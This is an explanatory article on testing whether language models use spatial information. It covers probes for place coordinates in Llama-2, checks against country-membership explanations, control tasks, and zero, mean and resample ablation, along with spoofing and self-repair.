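# Testing whether language models use spatial information: ablating and steering neurons and directions

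## Neurons, directions and spatial information in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, some of which carry spatial information. The best-known example is geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama-2 models and used linear regression to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the regression explained 91 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world that were not used to fit it.

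That result shows what an outside observer can compute from the activations, but not whether the model's own later computation depends on the same information. Researchers can test this by removing or overwriting the information and seeing what the model writes next. These experiments act on neurons and on directions, which are easiest to understand by following one sentence through a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

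### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. From then on it keeps one running vector per token, with 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

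$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream, $\mathbf{a}$ the output of the layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of its feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The formula contains only additions, so a layer can erase something an earlier layer wrote only by adding its opposite.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", whose starting vector is the same in every text, so attention has to bring in any information about the Eiffel Tower from earlier tokens. Studies of factual recall that Gurnee and Tegmark summarise trace such facts to the early and middle feed-forward layers, usually at the last token of the name, which here is "Tower".

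In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared the internal components active before and after the edit. The components that disappeared, which were candidates for producing "Paris", clustered at the final token in layers 15 to 25. The model has 26 layers, so these are the last ones before the output.

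After the final layer the model turns the vector at "of" into scores. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the result for each token is its logit, an unnormalised score. The logit of "Paris" is thus the dot product of the final vector with the "Paris" column. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* draws out a useful consequence in its 2023 account of the residual stream: the final vector is a sum of everything the layers wrote, so the logit is a sum too, with one term for each block's contribution. (This sets aside the rescaling that many models apply just before the output.)

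A function called softmax then converts logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Experimenters often report this difference instead of either probability alone.

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. If that token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If an experimenter disables some component and the probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30, an increase of 2.08. An increase of $\Delta$ means that the probability of the true token shrank by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, which is eight in this example.

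### Neurons and the directions they read and write

A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. There are a lot of them: Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in every layer. In most recent models each neuron has three weight vectors, all of the same length as the residual stream, and training fixes them for good. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the computation. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream after a normalising step that rescales it, the neuron's activation is

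$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

and the neuron adds $h\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and squashes large negative ones almost to zero. The gate weights therefore largely decide whether the neuron is on, and the sign of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ decides whether it adds its output vector or subtracts it.

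A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction is the dot product of the two, and it measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. If the projections of place names onto a direction rise steadily with the places' latitudes, that direction encodes latitude. A direction can combine all 4,096 entries of the activation vector, so no single entry has to represent latitude.

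Each of a neuron's three weight vectors, scaled to length one, is a direction. The neuron reads the directions of its gate and input weights, meaning that its activation depends on the projections of the residual stream onto them, and it writes the direction of its output weights. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Gurnee and Tegmark used it to find "space neurons" by searching Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights pointed nearly the same way as the directions their regression had found for place coordinates.

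Gerstner and Schütze applied the same measure inside each neuron, comparing what it reads with what it writes, in 12 models including Llama-2-7B. In the early-to-middle layers, neurons that manipulate their own input mostly add more of what they detect, while in later layers they tend to remove it. Some neurons fall in between and write something related to what they detect; the paper's example is detecting Ireland and writing Dublin. A neuron like that would affect answers about cities without encoding a coordinate, so a link between a neuron and geography doesn't establish what the neuron encodes.

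A high activation is also a poor guide to a neuron's effect. Many neurons write to the stream at once, and *RACE* (2026) points out that a neuron can activate strongly but contribute little if its output lies mostly in directions that other neurons cancel.

### Superposition

A language model usually has far more properties to encode than it has neurons or dimensions, so it represents them as directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between them. This is called superposition. A single neuron then overlaps with several of these directions and responds to unrelated things, and a single variable such as latitude draws on many neurons. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that disabling one neuron therefore disturbs more than the function the experimenter meant to target.

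Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan and found a separate direction for each of 4,516 intersections in a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions. Ninety per cent of the variation among these directions fits in 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1 degrees, a cosine of about 0.67, so when the model writes one intersection strongly, the neighbouring direction registers about two thirds as much.

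Spreading a function across neurons also creates redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identified six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing several at once disrupted it. An experimenter who had tested only one might have concluded that it did nothing. Such compact groups are uncommon, however. The groups the search found explained the contribution of even a single layer on only 10.3 per cent of test prompts.

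One response to superposition is to analyse directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few components chosen from a long list. Each component has a fixed direction, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing. Some features look geographical. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of features in the model Mistral-7B that responds to "Chicago" and "Paris", to "France", and to "Europe".

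Features don't solve the problem, though. The rewritten vector only approximates the original, and whatever the autoencoder misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. Friedman and Song, who worked with a closely related type of feature, repeat an earlier finding that changing one feature rarely moves a logit, because a concept is split across several features. Neurons may also be a better unit than their reputation suggests. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement and found that about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for its preference between singular and plural. When chosen with a good method, neurons gave as compact an account as autoencoder features did.

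### Three kinds of spatial variable

The spatial variable under test may be the location of a real place, a relation given in the prompt, or a position that changes as the text goes on. The model gets each from a different source.

The name of a real place, such as "Caspian Sea", doesn't indicate where the place is, so the model has to supply the location from the weights it learned in training. The spatial output may be the name of a city, country or continent, a latitude in figures, or a word that depends indirectly on location, such as the type of climate.

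A language model can answer a question about location correctly without using coordinates. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found a small cluster of neurons for the intermediate step. When they suppressed this cluster, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The model was using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which is a kind of spatial knowledge but doesn't require coordinates. Similarly, a model can complete the Eiffel Tower prompt with only a stored association between the tower and the word "Paris". To test whether a model uses coordinates, an experimenter needs an output that should change when the coordinates change.

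A spatial relation comes from the prompt itself. After "The cup is to the left of the plate, so the plate is to the right of the", the correct continuation is "cup", and the model could not have learned from its training data how these particular objects were arranged. The spatial output is a relation word (left, right, above, below), a yes or no, or the name of one of the objects. Models that accept images do the same task by converting patches of the picture into vectors and processing them along with the words, and the relation may not appear in the text. For text alone, Gurnee and Tegmark credit Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas with showing in 2021 that a linear readout recovers the changing properties and relations of the things a passage describes.

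A tracked position is one the model has to keep up to date. In Beckmann and colleagues' Manhattan experiment, the input is an origin, a destination and the turns taken so far, written as compass points such as N, NW or E. No token names the intersection the taxi has reached. The model outputs the next turn, and an experimenter can check whether the street grid allows that turn at the taxi's true position and whether it leads towards the destination. Board games pose a similar problem, because each move changes the state of the board.

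Sometimes spatial information shows up only in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with random walks on a hidden four-by-four grid. The model saw only words, each picked at random from the four assigned to the current cell. No single next word was correct, so the evidence of spatial knowledge came from the logits. Given enough of this text, the model assigned clearly different logits to words from cells next to the current one and words from cells further away.

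### Readable by a researcher, read by the model

For all three kinds of variable, researchers may be able to decode information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, even though nothing in the pond uses the word.

A transformer can encode latitude without using it. Suppose a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in the residual stream encodes latitude. Moving the stream by an amount $c$ along $\mathbf{d}$ changes the input to a later neuron with reading weights $\mathbf{w}$ by $c\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})$, ignoring normalisation. If $\mathbf{w}$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf{d}$, the change is zero. If this holds for every later set of weights that takes input from the stream, whether in attention, the feed-forward blocks or the matrix that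 produces the logits, latitude would pass through the remaining layers without affecting any prediction, and a regression would still recover it just as accurately.

Whether a model uses spatial information can depend on the prompt. When the model processes "Tower", it has no access to the words that follow, so training favours a representation that can serve any question that might come next, as Gurnee and Tegmark observe. Latitude could be present at that token because it helps with sentences about the weather, yet play no part when the task is to name the city. An experiment that finds no use of latitude on one prompt therefore does not rule out its use on another.

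Researchers use four tools to study whether language models use spatial information. A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a spatial variable from the language model's activations without changing the language model. Ablation removes the information that a neuron or direction carries, for instance by setting the neuron's activation to zero, to see whether the spatial output fails without it. Steering adds to a neuron or direction, or holds it at a fixed level, so that it encodes a value the experimenter chose, to see whether the output changes to match. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input. For example, an experimenter might save an activation from "The capital of France is", insert it while the model processes "The capital of Germany is", and check whether the model outputs "Paris"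 instead of "Berlin".

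## What it means that location can be decoded

A spatial variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations on examples the probe wasn't trained on. The standard demonstration for geography is still Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 work, in which they fitted a ridge regression to the activations of Llama-2. Newer work uses different models and probes, but the question of what a good score means has changed little.

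### The 2023 probe and its successors

Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 names of places around the world, keeping only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, at every layer. For a single layer this gives a matrix $A$ with one row per place and one column per entry of the residual stream. A second matrix, $Y$, holds each place's true latitude and longitude. Ridge regression then finds the weights

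$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each coordinate has 8,192 weights, enough to fit many chance patterns in the training data, and the penalty limits this overfitting. To predict the position of a new place, the experimenter multiplies its activation vector by $\hat{W}$. The two columns of $\hat{W}$, scaled to length one, are the latitude and longitude directions that the experimenter can then ablate or steer.

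The usual score is $R^2$, the share of variance explained. On world places it was 0.881 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.911 for the largest. Within New York City the largest model reached only 0.359. Many of the New York names are obscure (schools, bridges, public housing), so the model may store less information about them. The score rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the score.

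Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It scored 0.926 on the world places, slightly better than the regression, and 0.312 on New York, slightly worse. The linear regression therefore recovers nearly all the location information that the neural network does.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three recent open models describe locations within Los Angeles and London. They clustered the models' activations and coloured a map of Los Angeles by cluster. Before fine-tuning, the colours were scattered almost at random. After they trained the models on pairs of locations and descriptions from Airbnb listings, a probe could predict coordinates from the activations with less error in all three models. It seems these models mostly have to learn city-scale geography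 from extra data. Some of the improvement may have been easy to achieve, though, because some versions of the training text contained the exact coordinates.

Location can even be decoded without a trained probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) did this with embeddings, the vectors that commercial models return for a piece of text. They took a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between the vectors in each pair, and ranked everything else by its cosine similarity to the resulting axis. The ranking recovered meaningful geographic order. With so few examples and no fitting, the method itself could have learned little of the geography.

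### Coordinates or country membership

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious doubt about their probe themselves. Suppose the model has no latitude direction at all, only a separate, nearly perpendicular direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ for each country $k$, which is active when a place lies in that country. Let $\phi_k$ be the average latitude of country $k$. The regression could then choose the weights

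$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_k \phi_k\, \mathbf{d}_k$$

and its prediction for any Norwegian town would be the average latitude of Norway. On a map of the whole world this looks rather good, because most countries are small compared with the distances between them. But the model would know only which country each place is in. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the labels in $Y$. A network can certainly store places as a long list of separate directions: Beckmann and colleagues' Manhattan model has one for each intersection.

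To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe once for each country, leaving out every place in that country, and then used it to predict the locations of those places. The regression cannot learn $\phi_k$ for a country that is absent from the training data. They measured the result by proximity error, which for a given place is the fraction of all places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not.

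The error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The predictions for a missing country were usually in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial arrangement and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

They also pointed out that the test cannot rule out membership features at many levels, some of which need not follow national borders. If the activations for Lisbon encode "Iberian", "southern European" and "Atlantic coast", a probe trained without any Portuguese places can still put Lisbon near Spain, even if the model doesn't represent latitude anywhere.

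For places in the United States, the probe for the 70B model reached an $R^2$ of 0.864. Country membership can't explain that, since all the places are in the same country, but state membership might. Leaving out whole states raised the proximity error from 0.121 to 0.188. In New York, leaving out whole boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. I would expect that if the New York probe had mostly learned which borough a name belongs to, but its scores were so low to begin with that it is hard to be sure.

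Models' answers about coordinates don't settle the matter either. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle GPS coordinates, GPT-5.1 matched coordinates to the right country 81.1 per cent of the time and to the right city 12.9 per cent. A model with only country-level information would show a gap like this, but so would a model with slightly imprecise coordinates, because a small error is more likely to put a point in the wrong city than in the wrong country.

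Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points, at several scales from continents downwards. This falls somewhere between the two hypotheses. With enough reference points, a set of membership features would be hard to distinguish from a coordinate system.

### Two models with identical activations

Even a perfect answer to the membership question would not show whether the model uses what it encodes. In an invented example, two models encode four cities identically, using two numbers for each. The cities are Oslo (latitude 59.9), Tromsø (69.6), Rome (41.9) and Palermo (38.1). The first number, $s$, is the latitude, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second, $c$, is a country code, which is 1 for Norway and −1 for Italy. The correlation between $s$ and $c$ is about 0.96.

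Both models classify the city's January as cold or mild. The latitude model outputs "cold" if $s$ is positive, regardless of $c$, and the country model outputs "cold" if $c$ is positive, regardless of $s$. They give the same output for all four cities.

When we fit a probe for latitude, the formula for $\hat{W}$ contains only the activations $A$, the labels $Y$ and the penalty $\lambda$. The activations and labels are the same for both models, and the formula doesn't include the weights that turn $s$ or $c$ into an answer. So any probe, linear or not, gets exactly the same score on the two models. More data or a better probe would not help tell them apart, because the difference between them is in those weights, which no probe of these activations takes as input.

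Changing $s$ does distinguish the two models. If an experimenter sets $s$ for Rome to Tromsø's value and leaves $c$ unchanged, the latitude model's output changes to "cold", while the country model's output stays "mild".

There is a catch, which comes from the ridge penalty. When two inputs are highly correlated, ridge regression spreads the weight over both. With $\lambda = 0.4$ in this example, the latitude probe puts a weight of 0.62 on $s$ and 0.33 on $c$, even though $s$ alone is the latitude. An experimenter who moves Rome's activations along the probe's direction therefore changes the country code as well:

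| Change to the activations for Rome | $s$ | $c$ | Latitude model | Country model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.81 | −1 | mild | mild |
| Set $s$ to Tromsø's value | 1.33 | −1 | cold | mild |
| Set $c$ to Norway's value | −0.81 | 1 | mild | cold |
| Move along the probe's direction until $s$ reaches Tromsø's value | 1.33 | 0.13 | cold | cold |

In the last row, the country model also changes its answer, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model uses latitude. This is a practical problem for any intervention that takes its direction from a probe, because nobody knows in advance which directions in a real language model are $s$ and $c$.

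### Checking the probe itself

Researchers have also worried that a high score reflects the probe's own capacity to learn more than what the activations contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word got which tag.

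A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the words, which is a reason to prefer linear probes, as Gurnee and Tegmark did.

Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe still identified the part of speech 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer, so it could evidently achieve most of its accuracy by recognising the word. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

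Gurnee and Tegmark report neither check for place names. An untrained Llama-2 would be an informative comparison, because about a quarter of the world names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and even random attention weights pass some trace of "Iowa" along to the last token. Hewitt and Liang's control task would be more useful here if it gave random locations to countries rather than to individual places, because nothing could predict a random location for a test place that isn't in the training data. If the probe learned the countries' random locations as well as it learned the real ones, country membership would be enough to explain its success.

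Researchers disagree about how much a control task proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation actually encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is a poor imitation of a real linguistic problem, because pure memorisation is the best possible way to perform it.

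Some newer controls are closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the relationship between position and label but removed any other relationship between the activations and their labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

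The same idea could be applied to geography by shuffling the coordinates among places in the same country and refitting the probe. A probe that relies only on country membership would do equally well before and after, because shuffling doesn't change the country averages. If the probe did better on the true coordinates, it would have to be using information about where places lie within their countries.

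### Encoding without need

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model might have no use for the property in the task at hand. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by deliberately making a property useless. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They trained a comparison set on the same number of ordinary pairs.

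A probe for tense did about as well on the dataset where tense was useless as on the comparison set. For the simplest type of network, it scored 82.2 per cent and 82.4 per cent respectively, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a survey of the field, lists this kind of control dataset separately from Hewitt and Liang's control task. The control dataset changes what the model learns from, while the control task changes only the labels that the probe has to predict.

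Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, but it was still the same whether or not the task required tense. They also trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this information, so spare capacity seems to partly explain why networks keep it.

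These models were small recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, so the numbers may not carry over to transformers. The logical point does, because one case of encoding without use is enough to show that encoding does not imply use. Unlike these models, a large language model learns from text of every kind, so latitude is probably useful to it somewhere, though perhaps not on the prompt under study.

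A high probe score doesn't show that a model can answer spatial questions. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on questions about districts in English cities, such as whether one is west of another or far from it. Linear probes identified the type of relation in the question (direction, distance, topology or a combination) more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This was an easy task, because the question itself contains words like "west" and "far". When the models answered yes or no without reasoning step by step, they were right in 48 to 56 per cent of cases, which is about chance. Because the probes looked for the type of question and not its answer, these results don't show that the models had the right answers and failed to use them. They do show that "the model encodes direction" may mean only that a probe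 can detect that a question is about direction, even if the model can't reliably tell which way one place lies from another.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the data in Gurnee and Tegmark's paper but rejected the conclusion, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Texts about Texas mention Dallas and Austin together, so any system that tracks which words occur together will pick up some geography. Researchers had extracted rough maps from much simpler text statistics as early as 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this earlier work, but note that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their better map doesn't really answer Marcus, because if ordinary text statistics already contain geography, we would expect to be able to decode it from a model that has learned those statistics very well.

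Marcus also passes on two points from Ernie Davis, his co-author on an earlier book. One is that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. This is true, but it results from how the experimenters set up the regression. Fiji lies on both sides of the 180th meridian, so two of its islands can have target values almost 360 degrees apart. The probe's output therefore doesn't establish whether the model's own representation closes into a loop. A probe for the sine and cosine of longitude could help to test that.

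Davis also proposes a test based on the published map, which puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. The model is asked how far one of these cities is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model is using the map, its answer should reproduce the map's error. Davis is very confident that it won't.

This is the right kind of test, because it looks for a consequence of the encoded location in what the model writes. But a negative result would be hard to interpret. The positions on the map are the probe's estimates, and a city may appear in the ocean because the regression misread activations that later layers read correctly. The model could also have memorised the distance from a table. Both problems become smaller if the experimenter overwrites a city's encoded position with a chosen value, instead of waiting for the probe to get one wrong. The experimenter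 can then check whether the distances, neighbours and climate that the model reports all change to match.

Gurnee and Tegmark took a first step toward this by switching off individual neurons and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. A successful intervention would answer the part of Marcus's objection about correlation. But he also wants a model of space to support reliable inferences on unfamiliar questions. To show that, an intervention would have to change the model's answers consistently across many different questions about the same place.

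## Ablation as a test of necessity

Millière and Buckner compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. By the same reasoning, if a model stops naming the right country for a city after its latitude direction is removed, it needed that direction. But the result can change with the prompt and the method of removal, so researchers have to specify both when they claim that a direction is necessary.

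### Defining necessity

Let $M$ be a model, $A$ a neuron or direction in it, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of inputs that make up a task, and $a$ the value that replaces $A$'s own. Write $M_A(x,a)$ for the model's output on input $x$ when the experimenter holds $A$ at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the correct answer. The damage done by the ablation is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a)) - \mathcal{L}(M(x))\big]$$

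$A$ is necessary for the task to the extent that $\Delta$ is large. For most purposes, an increase of 2 counts as failure because it makes the correct answer about seven times less likely, but an increase of 0.05 does not. The result holds for the model, task, inputs and replacement value tested, and changing any of these can change $\Delta$.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines importance in nearly the same way but measures loss against the intact model's own predictions, so a component that produces the model's mistakes also counts as important. In what the paper calls total ablation, the replacement must carry no information about the current input. Adding random noise to an activation doesn't qualify, because the noisy value still depends on the original.

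The three usual replacements for a neuron's activation $h(x)$ all qualify:

$$\text{zero: } h(x) \to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h(x) \to \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x')] \qquad \text{resample: } h(x) \to h(x'),\; x' \text{ random}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.4 for Oslo, 3.2 for Paris, 3.0 for Rome and 2.8 for Cairo. Zero ablation sets all four to 0, and mean ablation sets all four to 3.1. Resample ablation might replace Oslo's 3.4 with Cairo's 2.8.

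To ablate a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

If $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection of $\mathbf{h}$ on $\mathbf{u}$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$. Subtracting $2.0\,\mathbf{u} = (1.2, 1.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection on $\mathbf{u}$ is zero. For mean ablation, the experimenter then adds back the average projection over the inputs. If that average is 0.5, the result is $(0.8, -0.6) + 0.5\,\mathbf{u} = (0.8, -0.6) + (0.3, 0.4) = (1.1, -0.2)$. Every input now has the same projection, 0.5, so this direction no longer distinguishes one place from another. The component at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ is unchanged.

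### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into its average and the deviation from that average on a particular input. It notes that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

For the neuron above, the average is 3.1, and only the deviations from it, which never exceed 0.3, depend on latitude. Suppose a later neuron needs the constant 3.1 to stay switched on. Zero ablation will switch that later neuron off and may ruin the answer, even if nothing in the model uses the small differences between cities. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the differences, so it is the better test here of whether the model uses latitude.

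Zero is the safer choice for other neurons. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 on names in New York and 0 on all others. If one name in ten is in New York, the neuron's mean activation is 0.4, a value it never takes. Zero ablation leaves the neuron unchanged on every name outside New York, but mean ablation adds a faint New York signal to all of them.

The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over French cities still encodes that the city is in France, so ablating with it tests only whether the model needs the information that distinguishes one French city from another. If the places in the data lie at about 40 degrees north on average, mean ablation gives every one of them the latitude of Madrid. The model may then answer wrongly because it has a false latitude rather than because it lacks one.

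### Damage from abnormal activations

A large drop in performance after ablation has two possible causes, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the ablation removes information that later layers needed. In spoofing, the replacement value misleads later layers, either because it resembles what a different input would produce or because it conflicts with the other activations. Such conflicting combinations never arose in training, so later layers may not handle them sensibly.

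Setting even an irrelevant component to zero can cause this kind of damage, because every component writes to the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is the more aggressive method. In its experiments on cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task, maintaining performance under zero ablation required keeping more components.

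Li and Janson estimated how much of the measured damage is spoofing. They searched for the constant value $a^*$ that does the least damage when it replaces the component on every input of the task. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant. Resample ablation draws a value at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants. None of these methods can do less expected damage than $a^*$. Since $a^*$ also gives the model no information about the input, any extra damage from the other methods must be spoofing.

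They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. So for a typical component in this task, most of the damage measured by the standard methods did not come from losing information. Even the best constant may mislead the model a little, so the share caused by lost information could be even smaller.

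The task is narrow, and the ablated components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the percentages may not hold for a single latitude neuron. Even so, a large drop under zero ablation alone is weak evidence that a model uses latitude. *Thinking Sparks!* rightly treats a large drop in its own zero-ablation results only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. Its mean ablations often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another.

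### When the output survives

A model can use latitude and still answer correctly after an ablation. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 for northern places and 0 for southern ones, and a later neuron produces "cold" if their sum is at least 1. Ablating either one of the two by setting its activation to 0 leaves the sum at 1 for northern places, so the model still answers "cold".

| Ablation (set to zero) | A for Oslo | B for Oslo | Answer |
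|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | cold |
| A only | 0 | 1 | cold |
| B only | 1 | 0 | cold |
| Both | 0 | 0 | mild |

Ablating either neuron alone leaves the behavior intact, but ablating both disrupts it, so only the pair is necessary. The six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied were similarly redundant. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 103 million neuron pairs.

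Suppose instead that B is active only when A is not. In the intact model B is always 0, so no probe could decode latitude from it. If the experimenter ablates A, B turns on and the answer is still "cold". This is self-repair, and it is harder to anticipate than a second copy because the backup is inactive until something fails.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by resampling. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects of ablation on the top answer's logit. The direct effect is the change caused by the layer's own output, with all later layers held at their original values. The total effect is the change when later layers are recomputed.

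For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of their input. For example, when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

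*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a single attention head whose direct effect on the correct answer is 0.5 logits. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The drop alone would therefore underestimate the head's contribution by more than half. If the drop exceeds the direct effect, the ablation has made later components perform worse, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

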